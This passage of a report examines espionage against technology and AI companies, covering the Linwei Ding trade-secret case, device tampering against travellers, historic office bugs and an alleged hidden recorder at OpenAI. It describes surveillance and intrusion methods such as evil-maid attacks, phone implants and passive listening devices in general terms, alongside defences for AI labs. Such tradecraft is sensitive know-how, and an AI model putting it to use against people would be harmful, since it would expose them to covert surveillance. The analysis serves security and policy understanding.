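Neither offence requires a government to have directed the theft. Before the trial, Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing. Chhabria refused, ruling that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that a benefit to a government can be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech*, 2025).

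A conviction for economic espionage would therefore not have shown that Ding was anyone's agent. The usual charge for that is acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. Juries convicted Ji and Mak of it, but prosecutors never charged Ding with it.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

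Judge Chhabria's main difficulty was with dates, because a defendant has to intend or know of the benefit when he commits the theft. Prosecutors had charged Ding over the files he uploaded up to April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies began that September. They replied that a jury could infer that he had such a plan as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download in December 2023, when he was already courting state bodies, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was a theft.

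This also explains how the charges could survive in 2025 and fail in 2026. The judge had let them go to trial largely because of a Zhisuan memo about selling services to public universities and local governments. It appears to be the memo that the indictment dates to 14 December 2023, about eight months after the last theft charged.

Chhabria also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The judge wrote that, at most, Ding had formed a plan by late 2023 "to make money off the Chinese government", in an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

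An acquittal doesn't prove that no state was involved. But the FBI had Ding's devices and accounts, and prosecutors showed the jury his private messages with Yuan and with his own staff. This evidence led to a recruiter, a business partner, a few employees and some investors. An intelligence officer could have used a channel that investigators never found, but everything Ding did can be explained without an officer's involvement.

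### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such serious conduct. He called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint, and ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

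The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. Prosecutors had alleged that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning of the sanctions. China's commerce ministry called the measures "egregious".

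The sanctions don't contradict the acquittal. The State Department relied on Congress's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which targets foreign persons involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from such a theft, and it did not have to find that the Chinese government had done so.

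### Talent programmes

A talent programme offers researchers working abroad a salary, research money, laboratory space or other rewards for bringing their knowledge to China. Such a programme falls between tasking and private theft. The state announces what kinds of work it will reward, and applicants decide what to propose. Many may offer only their own expertise, and wanting to help China succeed is not a crime, as one of Ding's prosecutors told the jury. But someone whose proposal depends on his employer's designs has a reason to steal them even if no official asks him to.

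Gong, who worked for an American defence company, left far clearer evidence of wanting to help a state than anything prosecutors found from the months when Ding was copying files. He applied for talent-programme money to develop high-performance converters, which turn analogue signals into digital data. According to the Justice Department, his applications pointed out that these parts determine the accuracy and range of radar systems and are often used in missile navigation. He later wrote in an email that he "took a risk" by travelling to China for the programmes, and that he had thought he could contribute to the country's military electronics. A judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison for stealing trade secrets.

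Offering rewards is a cheap way for a government to obtain technology without exposing an intelligence officer to arrest, but it gives the government little control. The government can say that it wants better computing infrastructure, but it has to wait for someone like Ding to apply, and it may not be able to tell whether his documents are complete or his claims are true. An official who answered an application by asking for a particular Google design would be tasking the applicant. The public record of Ding's case contains no such reply, and he applied only after the thefts.

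### Did the court miss a state, or did officials invent one?

One view is that courts look for government orders in a system that works through incentives. A government that publishes its technological goals and rewards people who meet them can benefit from thefts it never requested. Ding quoted Chinese national policies on AI in his pitch to investors, and his list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer company, a ministry's think tank and Lingang Group. If his company had succeeded, Chinese state bodies could have ended up using Google's methods, whatever his motive for copying them.

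That is a good reason to worry about such thefts, but it doesn't show that the law fails to cover thefts motivated by state incentives. Economic espionage doesn't require orders from a state, so a thief who copies files to win a state grant can be guilty of it. If Ding had applied to the talent programme in early 2022, prosecutors would have had a much stronger case. The argument can also be taken too far. State-owned companies, public universities and local governments are natural customers for a supercomputing business in China, so almost anyone who stole this technology to start a company there could be said to serve the state.

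The opposite view is that officials call ordinary theft espionage when the thief is Chinese. Much of the support for this view comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in the first Trump administration and ended under Biden in 2022. The Wire China describes the initiative's prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures. Prosecutors accused one defendant, Professor Anming Hu, of hiding his ties to a Chinese university. In 2021 a judge acquitted him on every charge because the evidence could not support a conviction. LexisNexis's *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) quotes the ruling.

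Chhabria had a similar suspicion about Ding's prosecution. Law360's *USA v. Ding* quotes him as saying in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. But unlike Hu's case, which collapsed completely, Ding's led to theft convictions that stand for now. And a company whose engineer took 14,000 pages and offered investors a copy of its platform would want him prosecuted whichever country he planned to sell it in.

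Officials overstated what they had proved. After the verdict, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", and FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) used almost the same words. Even the jury's original verdict didn't establish that, because someone can hope to benefit a government without acting for it. On the public evidence, Ding stole for himself and later looked for customers in the Chinese state. Evidence that a Chinese official had asked for Google's designs before the thefts would change that assessment. The Justice Department could win an appeal without showing that anyone had given Ding instructions, so a win would not change it.

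## Secret entry and tampering with travellers' devices

An intelligence service can steal what an employee carries even if he never cooperates or talks to anyone, for example by copying his laptop while he is at dinner. Surreptitious entry means going into a room or building secretly and trying to leave no trace. Device tampering means copying a device's data or adding an implant while the device is out of its owner's hands. The two often go together, because a hotel room is a good place to find an unattended laptop, but either can happen alone. A burglar may photograph papers and ignore the computer, and a police officer can tamper with a phone that its owner handed over at the station.

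In an open border search, an officer takes the device in front of its owner, who can then warn his employer and change his passwords. Remote spyware reaches a device over a network, so nobody has to be near it. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) describes Serbian authorities using both Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group that can infect phones remotely, and NoviSpy, a Serbian-made program that officers installed on Android phones they were holding. An open search can also involve secret tampering, since an officer may seize a phone openly and install spyware in private.

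### Why travel helps the attacker

In his own country, an engineer usually keeps his laptop in a guarded office or at his house, and foreign officers who break into either risk arrest. If he visits the country that wants his employer's technology, the police are on the intruders' side. The state can get his room key from the hotel, take his device aside at the border and monitor the guest network. He is also unlikely to take his laptop to every meal, and he doesn't know who else can open his door.

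A service working in a third country has few of these powers, but it can still get at a device while its owner is away. It can also try to reach a network from the street, as Russian officers did outside a target's building in The Hague before the Dutch authorities caught them.

An operation of this kind has four stages: finding out where the target will stay, getting time with the device, copying data or installing an implant, and returning the device. The best public evidence for each stage comes from a different case.

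### Finding out where the target will stay

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, automated the first stage with a system called Royal Concierge. Der Spiegel revealed it in 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor. According to CIO Australia, GCHQ launched the system in 2010 to monitor booking confirmations that 350 upscale hotels sent to government email addresses. The Express Tribune's *‘Royal concierge’* says the aim was to learn a diplomat's city and hotel at the time of booking, so GCHQ's technical staff would have time to prepare.

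The documents are good evidence that GCHQ could learn where diplomats would stay, but weaker evidence about what happened next, because a list of bookings does not show that anyone entered a room. The system would have missed an AI researcher who booked through a company or personal account. But an intelligence service that could read a lab's email could search it for hotel confirmations in the same way.

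A host does not need such a system. Xu Yanjun and his MSS colleagues arranged their visitors' trips, so they knew the dates in advance.

### Getting time with the device

According to the Justice Department, the MSS also took Xu's visitors, whom he called his "guests", to dinner while he and his colleagues hacked or copied the computers left in the visitors' hotel rooms. A dinner invitation gets a visitor out of his room without making him suspicious, and his hosts can see when he is about to leave the meal.

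The department based its statement on court documents and trial testimony, but it did not say how many computers the MSS copied or what was on them. The jury found that Xu had joined a conspiracy to steal aviation secrets, but the Sixth Circuit explained that jurors did not have to agree on any specific act within the conspiracy. They could therefore have convicted him without accepting the evidence about hotel rooms.

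Someone close to the target may get time with a device without secret entry, as Alice Huang could have with the devices Jensen Huang left with her. Police can get access by detaining the owner. In 2024 the Russian authorities held Kirill Parubets, a programmer accused of sending money to Ukraine, for more than two weeks, according to The Record's *Russian authorities seized phone from detainee, infected it with spyware*.

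### Copying data or adding an implant

Copying a device gives an intelligence service whatever is on it that day. An implant can also collect what the owner later writes, says and opens, but the owner could find it.

Chinese police use a tool called Massistant to copy data from phones. Lookout (2025), a mobile security company, found that it can collect a phone's location data, text messages, images, audio and contacts, and that it works with a program on an officer's desktop computer. Lookout also warned of the risk to people travelling to and within mainland China. SecurityWeek's *Mobile Forensics Tool Used by Chinese Law Enforcement Dissected* reports that installing it requires physical access to the phone. The presumed maker is Xiamen Meiya Pico, a Chinese surveillance company that the US government sanctioned in 2021.

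Cybersecurity Help's *China's Massistant tool collects mobile data via USB or Wi-Fi* reports that Massistant does not contact outside servers, so it appears to be a copying tool and not a lasting implant. Schneier's *New Mobile Phone Forensics Tool* notes that it leaves evidence on the phone, so a traveller who has the phone examined may learn what happened. The samples date from mid-2019 to early 2023, and the police may have a better tool by now. The evidence of its use is mainly domestic. In 2019 the journalist Muyi Xiao reported that police had put an earlier version on Chinese citizens' phones, which is a reason for foreign visitors to be careful but not evidence that officers target them for their employers' secrets.

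The hackers behind the DarkHotel campaign reached travellers' computers without entering their rooms. They broke into the Wi-Fi networks of luxury hotels and tricked selected guests into installing malicious software. *The Darkhotel APT*, by Kaspersky Lab, the Russian security company that exposed the campaign in 2014, says the hackers kept this ability for several years. Their targets included chief executives, senior vice-presidents, sales and marketing directors, and top research and development staff, a group that would cover senior researchers at an AI lab.

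DarkHotel is closer to remote hacking than to burglary, and the group also sent targets malicious emails that exploited unknown flaws in Adobe's Flash software. But the hotel attacks depended on travel, because the victims had to join a network that the hackers already controlled. Kaspersky Lab says the group took what it could from the first contact, deleted its traces and never attacked the same person twice, though Kaspersky may have missed repeat attacks. If Kaspersky is right, a company would have had little chance of catching the group by watching an executive's next trip.

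### Returning the device

Implants have turned up on phones that police in Russia and Serbia returned to their owners. FSB officers raided Parubets's flat in spring 2024, took his devices and, he says, beat him. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that he faced a possible life sentence for treason and that the FSB returned the devices after he agreed to inform on a friend who opposed the war.

Soon after the FSB coerced Parubets into becoming an informant, he found something suspicious on his phone. *Something to Remember Us By* (2024), a joint investigation by Citizen Lab and the legal aid group First Department, identified it as spyware resembling a known family called Monokle. It could track the phone's location, record calls and keystrokes, and read messages in encrypted apps, which protect messages in transit but not from spyware on either phone. The FSB could have used it to check whether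 Parubets was doing what he had agreed to do.

Police in Serbia unlocked an independent journalist's phone with a tool from Cellebrite, which sells such equipment to investigators. Amnesty International found forensic evidence that someone installed NoviSpy while the police had the phone, and that the phone had to be unlocked first. NoviSpy is spyware that can capture personal data and turn on the microphone or camera remotely. When Amnesty published its findings, the journalist still did not know what the authorities had taken.

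These are strong cases because outside experts examined the phones. The targets were domestic critics rather than visiting engineers, but a state that can do this to a journalist's phone could do it to a visitor's. These cases may also be unusually easy to detect, because both men knew the authorities had taken their phones. An engineer who returns from dinner to find his laptop where he left it has no such reason to have it checked.

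### The Syrian reactor photographs

In the best-known story of this kind, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, obtained photographs of a secret nuclear reactor from a Syrian official's computer. Syria was building the reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Published accounts agree that the official was abroad and had left the computer unattended, but differ on nearly every other detail.

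Makovsky's New Yorker article *The Silent Strike* (2012) identifies the official as Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, who was in Vienna for a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Der Spiegel's earlier version, which appears in The New Republic, is about an unnamed senior official in London. In *Mossad hacked Syrian laptop before bombing nuclear facility*, Cluley quotes Der Spiegel's description of the files. *4 Highlights from Israel's Secret Operation in Syria*, a post on the blog Code and Dagger, gives a third version.

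| Account | Place | Date | Method | What Mossad obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makovsky | Othman's home in Vienna | Early March 2007 | Officers entered and copied information in under an hour | Top-secret information |
| Der Spiegel, in The New Republic and Cluley | A hotel in Kensington, London | Late 2006 | Officers installed a program that secretly sends out data | Construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs |
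| Code and Dagger | A hotel room in Vienna | During a meeting of the atomic agency | Officers broke in and copied everything | Data including nearly three dozen photographs from inside the building |

The third version may be a mistake in retelling, because it cites the New Yorker but moves the break-in from a home to a hotel. The London and Vienna accounts are harder to reconcile. Mossad might have carried out two operations, or one journalist's sources might have been mistaken or hiding the details. Code and Dagger reports that Israeli officials apparently would not confirm the break-in.

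Some of the pictures may have come from a person rather than a computer. Ynetnews places the laptop in London but also reports that Mossad recruited an employee at the reactor, who supplied numerous photographs and a video from inside. If that is true, the laptop was a less important source than most retellings suggest.

Later events are easier to establish. Brookings reports that Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, briefed the US national security adviser on the reactor in April 2007. The Israeli air force destroyed it on 6 September, and Israel officially acknowledged the attack in March 2018, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*. A theft in late 2006 or early March 2007 would have left time for the April briefing. It is reasonable to believe that Mossad took photographs of the reactor from an official's computer, but not to rely on any single account of how it did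 so.

The photographs were valuable because Israel needed only to identify the building, not to build one. Similarly, a stolen slide could reveal that an AI lab had trained a model with a dangerous capability, without giving the thief any way to reproduce it.

### What an AI researcher's laptop would yield

A copied laptop or phone would probably contain messages, contacts, documents and a calendar. It might also hold code, the results of recent experiments and credentials for the lab's systems. Together these could reveal the lab's plans and several of its algorithmic insights, and they would show an intelligence service which colleagues to approach next.

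An intruder is much less likely to find model weights on a traveller's laptop. Many laptops hold one terabyte or less, which is too little for a frontier model's weights, and most researchers have no reason to carry them. A smaller experimental model might fit. Otherwise, the laptop helps an intruder obtain weights only if it can connect to the machines that store them.

An implant could provide that route once the owner connects to his employer's network. Xu appears to have tried this against the French engine maker Safran. A Safran project manager testified that malware infected his laptop on a visit to China in January 2014, according to WCPO's *Prosecutors tie alleged spymaster Yangun Xu to malware attack*. With an implant in place, an attacker would still have to get past the lab's access controls and move the weights out unnoticed. Labs may nevertheless want to stop employees from travelling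 with any device that can download the weights.

### What protects a device, and what does not

A loaner is a nearly empty laptop or phone that a company issues for one trip. It limits what a thief can copy, and the company can wipe or discard it afterwards so that an implant never reaches the office. It does not protect what the traveller does on it, such as reading mail in his usual mailbox, which an implant can also read. A loaner also does little good if he brings his own phone, or if he copies files to a computer his employer doesn't control, as the GE engineer David Zheng did before he went to China.

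Encryption at rest scrambles the data stored on a device until someone unlocks it. There is some evidence that it can keep a state from reading a device's files. Russian authorities confiscated the phone and MacBook of an activist, Andrei Pivovarov, when they arrested him. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* found that they opened the phone, but according to an official Russian report, they could not extract the laptop's files because of its encryption. This was one failure by one ministry, and another service might have succeeded. Citizen Lab considers it possible that the phone's contents later helped the authorities target other opponents of the government who had gone abroad.

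Encryption works best on a device that is switched off and never returned to its owner, because an owner who gets it back will unlock it. In an "evil maid" attack, named after the hotel employee who might carry it out, someone with brief access alters the computer so that it captures the password the next time the owner types it. Schneier, in *Mossad Hacked Syrian Official's Computer*, argues from the Syrian case that temporary possession can be enough to get around encryption. Modern laptops check their start-up software for tampering, which makes the attack harder, but an attacker might still exploit a flaw in the check or add a piece of hardware. Encryption also doesn't help if police force the owner to unlock the device.

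A hardware-backed key is a secret that stays inside a chip, either in the computer or in a small separate token. The chip proves to the lab's systems that it holds the key without releasing it, so a thief who copies the laptop's storage does not get the key, and any credentials he copies are much less useful. A token kept in the laptop's bag may be stolen with the laptop, though requiring a touch or a PIN for each sign-in makes the stolen token harder to use. Hardware-backed keys offer less protection against an implant, which can wait for the owner to sign in and then act through his session, even if each sign-in requires a touch or a PIN.

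The three measures work better together. A lab could issue an encrypted loaner device with a hardware-backed key, block it from research systems for the whole trip and never reconnect it afterwards. A thief might then get only a few days of messages. But the researcher could do little work on the trip and would be tempted to use another device.

According to the Sixth Circuit, the government explained that Xu wanted Zheng's files on a separate drive as a backup, in case he could not open them on the company laptop. Xu was carrying his own laptop, which had an encrypted hard drive, when he was arrested.

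### China's restrictions on its own AI researchers

China has reportedly gone further than any of these measures by telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared these experts might divulge confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as a bargaining chip. GZERO Media (2025) describes the advice as warnings from officials in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai, not a formal ban.

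The reported fears were about what travellers might say or what harm they might come to, so the advice is weak evidence that China expects the United States to tamper with their laptops. It does suggest that Beijing thinks a travelling researcher could give away something important, since researchers who leave their devices at home can still reveal what they know.

China has since gone beyond advice and restricted travel. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, May 2026) cites unnamed people who said that some leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. It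 is unclear how many people either rule affects. Keeping researchers at home protects their laptops and limits whom they can meet, but The Business Times notes that the policy may push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers.

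## Listening devices in offices

Technical surveillance of a room means using hidden equipment to capture what people say or do there. An intelligence service that copies a laptop gets the files stored on it, but people often say things in meetings that they would not write down. A hidden microphone, or bug, could record executives discussing the lowest price their company would accept, or a research director explaining why they dropped a project.

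Someone has to install a bug where it can pick up the conversation but stay hidden. It needs power, and a battery small enough to hide soon runs down. The sound has to get out by radio, by cable or on a memory card that somebody collects. Solving one of these problems can make another worse. A transmitter uses power and gives off a signal that a search team can detect, while somebody has to come back for a device that only records.

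### Moscow and Addis Ababa

Soviet intelligence solved these problems in two ways at American diplomatic posts. It bugged a carved Great Seal in the ambassador's Moscow residence and a set of IBM typewriters, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) investigated under the codename GUNMAN. The third case, at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, is disputed.

| | Great Seal | IBM typewriters | African Union |
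|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Inside a wooden carving on a wall | Inside the typewriters | Desks and walls, according to Le Monde |
| Power | A radio beam from outside the building | Batteries or the typewriter's own supply | Unknown |
| Way out | The reflected beam | Short radio bursts | Unknown |
| Installer | The Americans, who hung up a gift | Probably Soviet technicians, before delivery | Unknown; a Chinese state company built the headquarters |
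| Undetected | 1945 to 1952 | 1976 to 1984 | Possibly 2012 to 2017 |

The device in the Great Seal had no battery or wiring. When Soviet operators aimed a radio beam at it, sound in the room moved a thin membrane, which altered the signal the device reflected. The operators could recover the conversation from that signal. With the beam off, there was no signal for a search team to find.

With the beam on, however, Western radio monitors also picked up voices from the residence, and American technicians began to search it. George Kennan, the ambassador in 1952, wrote in his memoirs that he dictated an old diplomatic dispatch to keep the Soviets listening while a technician traced the signal.

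Soviet technicians put implants in 16 typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad, according to *Learning from the Enemy*, Sharon Maneki's declassified history for the NSA. The implants revealed what a secretary was typing by detecting the movement of the parts that positioned the printing ball, not by capturing sound. They could be very hard to find from their radio signals, because they transmitted only in bursts and the Soviets could switch them off when inspectors were around.

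The NSA found the implants after an ally discovered a Soviet bug in its own communications equipment and warned the United States. In 1984 the agency replaced the embassy's electronic equipment and shipped the old machines home, where its technicians X-rayed them and found the first implant that July. Searches of the embassy had missed the implants, even though the Americans knew that the Soviets had bugged the ambassador's residence decades earlier.

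The African Union case rests mainly on anonymous sources. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the organization's Chinese-funded headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. It also reported that a later search had found microphones in desks and walls. China called the report absurd, and the African Union's leadership also denied it.

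These are separate allegations, and evidence for one does little to prove the other. Nightly transfers from a server would be a computer intrusion, which needs no microphone. If the search team did find microphones, that would not show who installed them or whether they worked. A builder has the opportunity to install them, and American officials found in the 1980s that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the new US embassy in Moscow. But nobody has published comparable technical evidence about Addis Ababa, so the microphones there are best treated as possible rather than established.

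### The device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the device was concealed in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September.

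The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) describes a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card. A television hid the board and could power it through its USB port. The company called the device sophisticated, but its parts were basic. Whoever planted it needed time alone in the room but did not need a government laboratory.

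The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October, and the company fired him the same day. Prosecutors say he had no authority to attend meetings in the room, but security cameras recorded him near it on several dates before staff found the device. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* adds that he allegedly used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars, senior executives' locations and meetings with outside partners.

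Investigators also found that a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife had sent prompts between 24 and 30 September about building, hiding and remotely listening to a recorder. Some prompts included the unique network address of the device they had found. The FBI believes Alfozan used the account himself, according to Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. The account shared several identifiers with his own.

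On 5 October, a camera allegedly recorded Alfozan entering the conference room and looking behind the television, where staff had found the device five days earlier. Around the same date, OpenAI's security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag. Alfozan had left the bag unattended elsewhere in the building, according to IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder*. If he did plant the first device, he may have come back to retrieve its memory card or to find out why it had stopped working.

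OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and work out where it came from. In an October statement quoted in The Western Journal's *FBI Says Saudi OpenAI Employee Bugged Company to Spy on Top Executives* (2026), the company said it had "no indications" of the employee "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data". OpenAI qualified this with "at this time", and prosecutors had not yet described what they had found on his computer. The statement also doesn't cover what people said in the room.

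### What prosecutors say he recorded

In a court filing on 23 November, prosecutors said Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and made AI-generated transcripts of some. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), he also appears to have uploaded at least some of them to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what looked like the terms, marked confidential, of a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

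Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, says a Saudi engineer at OpenAI secretly recorded more than 160 hours of company meetings. The recordings include at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors say he was absent from many of the meetings and had no right to attend them.

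The device from the television cannot have made all of these recordings during the stay that OpenAI identified. Running continuously from the start of 28 September to the end of 30 September, it would have captured at most 72 hours. Recordings from earlier in the month would also predate the chatbot prompts about building a recorder. Alfozan may have used another device, left one in the room on earlier occasions, or recorded some conversations on a phone. The method matters because OpenAI needs to know which rooms he recorded as well as which meetings. Staff found this device within days, but somebody may have been recording there for about three weeks before anyone noticed.

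### The Saudi contacts and the defence's account

Prosecutors say that Alfozan was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government while making the recordings. His contacts in August and September allegedly included Abdullah Alswaha, the communications minister, who joined a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. Alfozan had repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. He looked up a visit that ministry officials made to OpenAI on 9 September, and later searched for internal messages about it.

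He had also exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with the unnamed member of the royal family who wanted him for a Saudi AI initiative. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that they were in contact as late as 5 October, the day he allegedly looked behind the television. His base salary was $385,000, and when the royal asked when he would leave OpenAI, he replied that he would not go until his stock vested.

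Alfozan's wife and baby son flew out of the United States the day after his arrest, on tickets a Saudi military official had allegedly paid for. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. These facts are relevant to whether he would flee, but are weaker evidence about the recordings. A government may help a citizen's family after an arrest without having been involved in the alleged crime.

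Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he has no "special or covert ties" to its government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intention.

Some of his Saudi contacts have an innocent explanation. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was regularly present where Silicon Valley and the kingdom do business, so his knowing the minister is unsurprising. He also hosted the minister at an event and searched for Saudi meetings in a tool his employer could monitor. An intelligence officer directing him would probably have discouraged both, as Xu Yanjun did when he told the GE engineer not to use his work email for sensitive material.

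Curiosity about electronics could explain why someone would build a recorder, and perhaps why they would test it, but not why they would transcribe dozens of confidential meetings and name the files by subject, as prosecutors allege he did.

But the careful filing does not show that he made the recordings for someone else. An engineer considering a senior job in Saudi Arabia might want to know what OpenAI hoped to gain from the kingdom, and could use that knowledge without passing the files to anyone. A message requesting the recordings before he made them, or records showing that a Saudi official had opened the files on Dropbox, would be much stronger evidence of a state's involvement.

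### The charge and the dispute over bail

A grand jury indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, and NDTV's *No Spy Story* confirms that this is the only count. He has pleaded not guilty. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The charge does not allege that he worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have not accused him of trade secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), but they have said that more serious charges may follow.

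Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to Alfozan's arrest by promising to protect American technology from "foreign threats". But in November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked as a foreign government's agent. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports this, citing the New York Times.

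The following week a prosecutor, Nick Parker, told a hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and "trade-secret material" on Alfozan's computer. These statements are compatible, because having a company's secrets on a computer does not by itself meet the legal test for stealing them, which also depends on whom he meant to benefit, as it did for Linwei Ding.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had refused to release Alfozan in October because he thought there was a significant risk that Alfozan would flee. The trial judge is Vince Chhabria, who threw out Ding's espionage convictions. At a hearing in November, Chhabria questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."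 Alfozan had to put up half the money himself, and three friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, arguing that his communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to leave. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the court scheduled a hearing on the request for 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

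### What a rival could learn from the recordings

According to the Department of Justice, people in the conference room often discussed OpenAI's unpublished research, product plans, technical progress, and dealings with governments and business partners. A rival that knew a product's launch date could release its own first, and knowing which project executives considered most promising could help it decide where to put its own researchers.

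Conversations about partnerships may be the most immediately useful to record. A company negotiating with OpenAI could learn what OpenAI had offered someone else, or how badly it needed the deal. A state could use the recording of the foreign government's meeting in the same way, much as Australia used the Dili bugs to hear East Timor's private deliberations over oil. Saudi Arabia would have had more than one reason to want the recordings, because Humain was talking to OpenAI and had also invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's competing AI company, xAI. Other governments and companies would have motives too.

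Listening devices are less certain to capture technical methods. Executives discussing research might say that one way of training a model had worked and another had failed, which could save a competitor months of experiments. They would be less likely to read out the code, list every setting or describe the data closely enough for someone to repeat the work, though a competitor with strong researchers could fill in many of the gaps.

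Model weights are far too large to convey in conversation. If all 160 hours were continuous speech at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would contain about 1.4 million words, or less than 10 megabytes of text, whereas a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A microphone might still pick up conversations about where a company keeps its weights or who can access them, which an intelligence service could use to choose its next target.

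Automatic transcription makes such recordings easier to exploit. In the 1940s, someone had to listen to the audio from the Great Seal bug or read a typed version. A language model can now search transcripts of a month of meetings for one project or customer, though the transcripts may get a technical term wrong or attribute a remark to the wrong person. One employee could therefore handle as much material as once required a team of listeners.

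If OpenAI establishes which meetings he recorded, it can repair some of the damage by changing a launch date or reopening a negotiation, and this may be why the careful file names are useful to the company too. It cannot make a research result secret again once someone else has heard it.

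## Signals leaked by equipment, and tampering with computing hardware

A receiver near a computer may pick up its emanations, unintended signals that reveal what the computer is processing, including information that a bug in a conference room would miss because nobody says it aloud. A spy can also tamper with the computer, as Soviet technicians did with the embassy typewriters, or with the equipment around it.

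### Where the signals come from

A computer represents data as voltages, and each change in voltage requires a brief pulse of current. The changing current gives off radio waves, with the computer's wires acting as small aerials. The pulses can also travel along power cables, telephone lines and water pipes. The size and timing of the pulses depend partly on the data, so someone who records these signals may be able to reconstruct the data.

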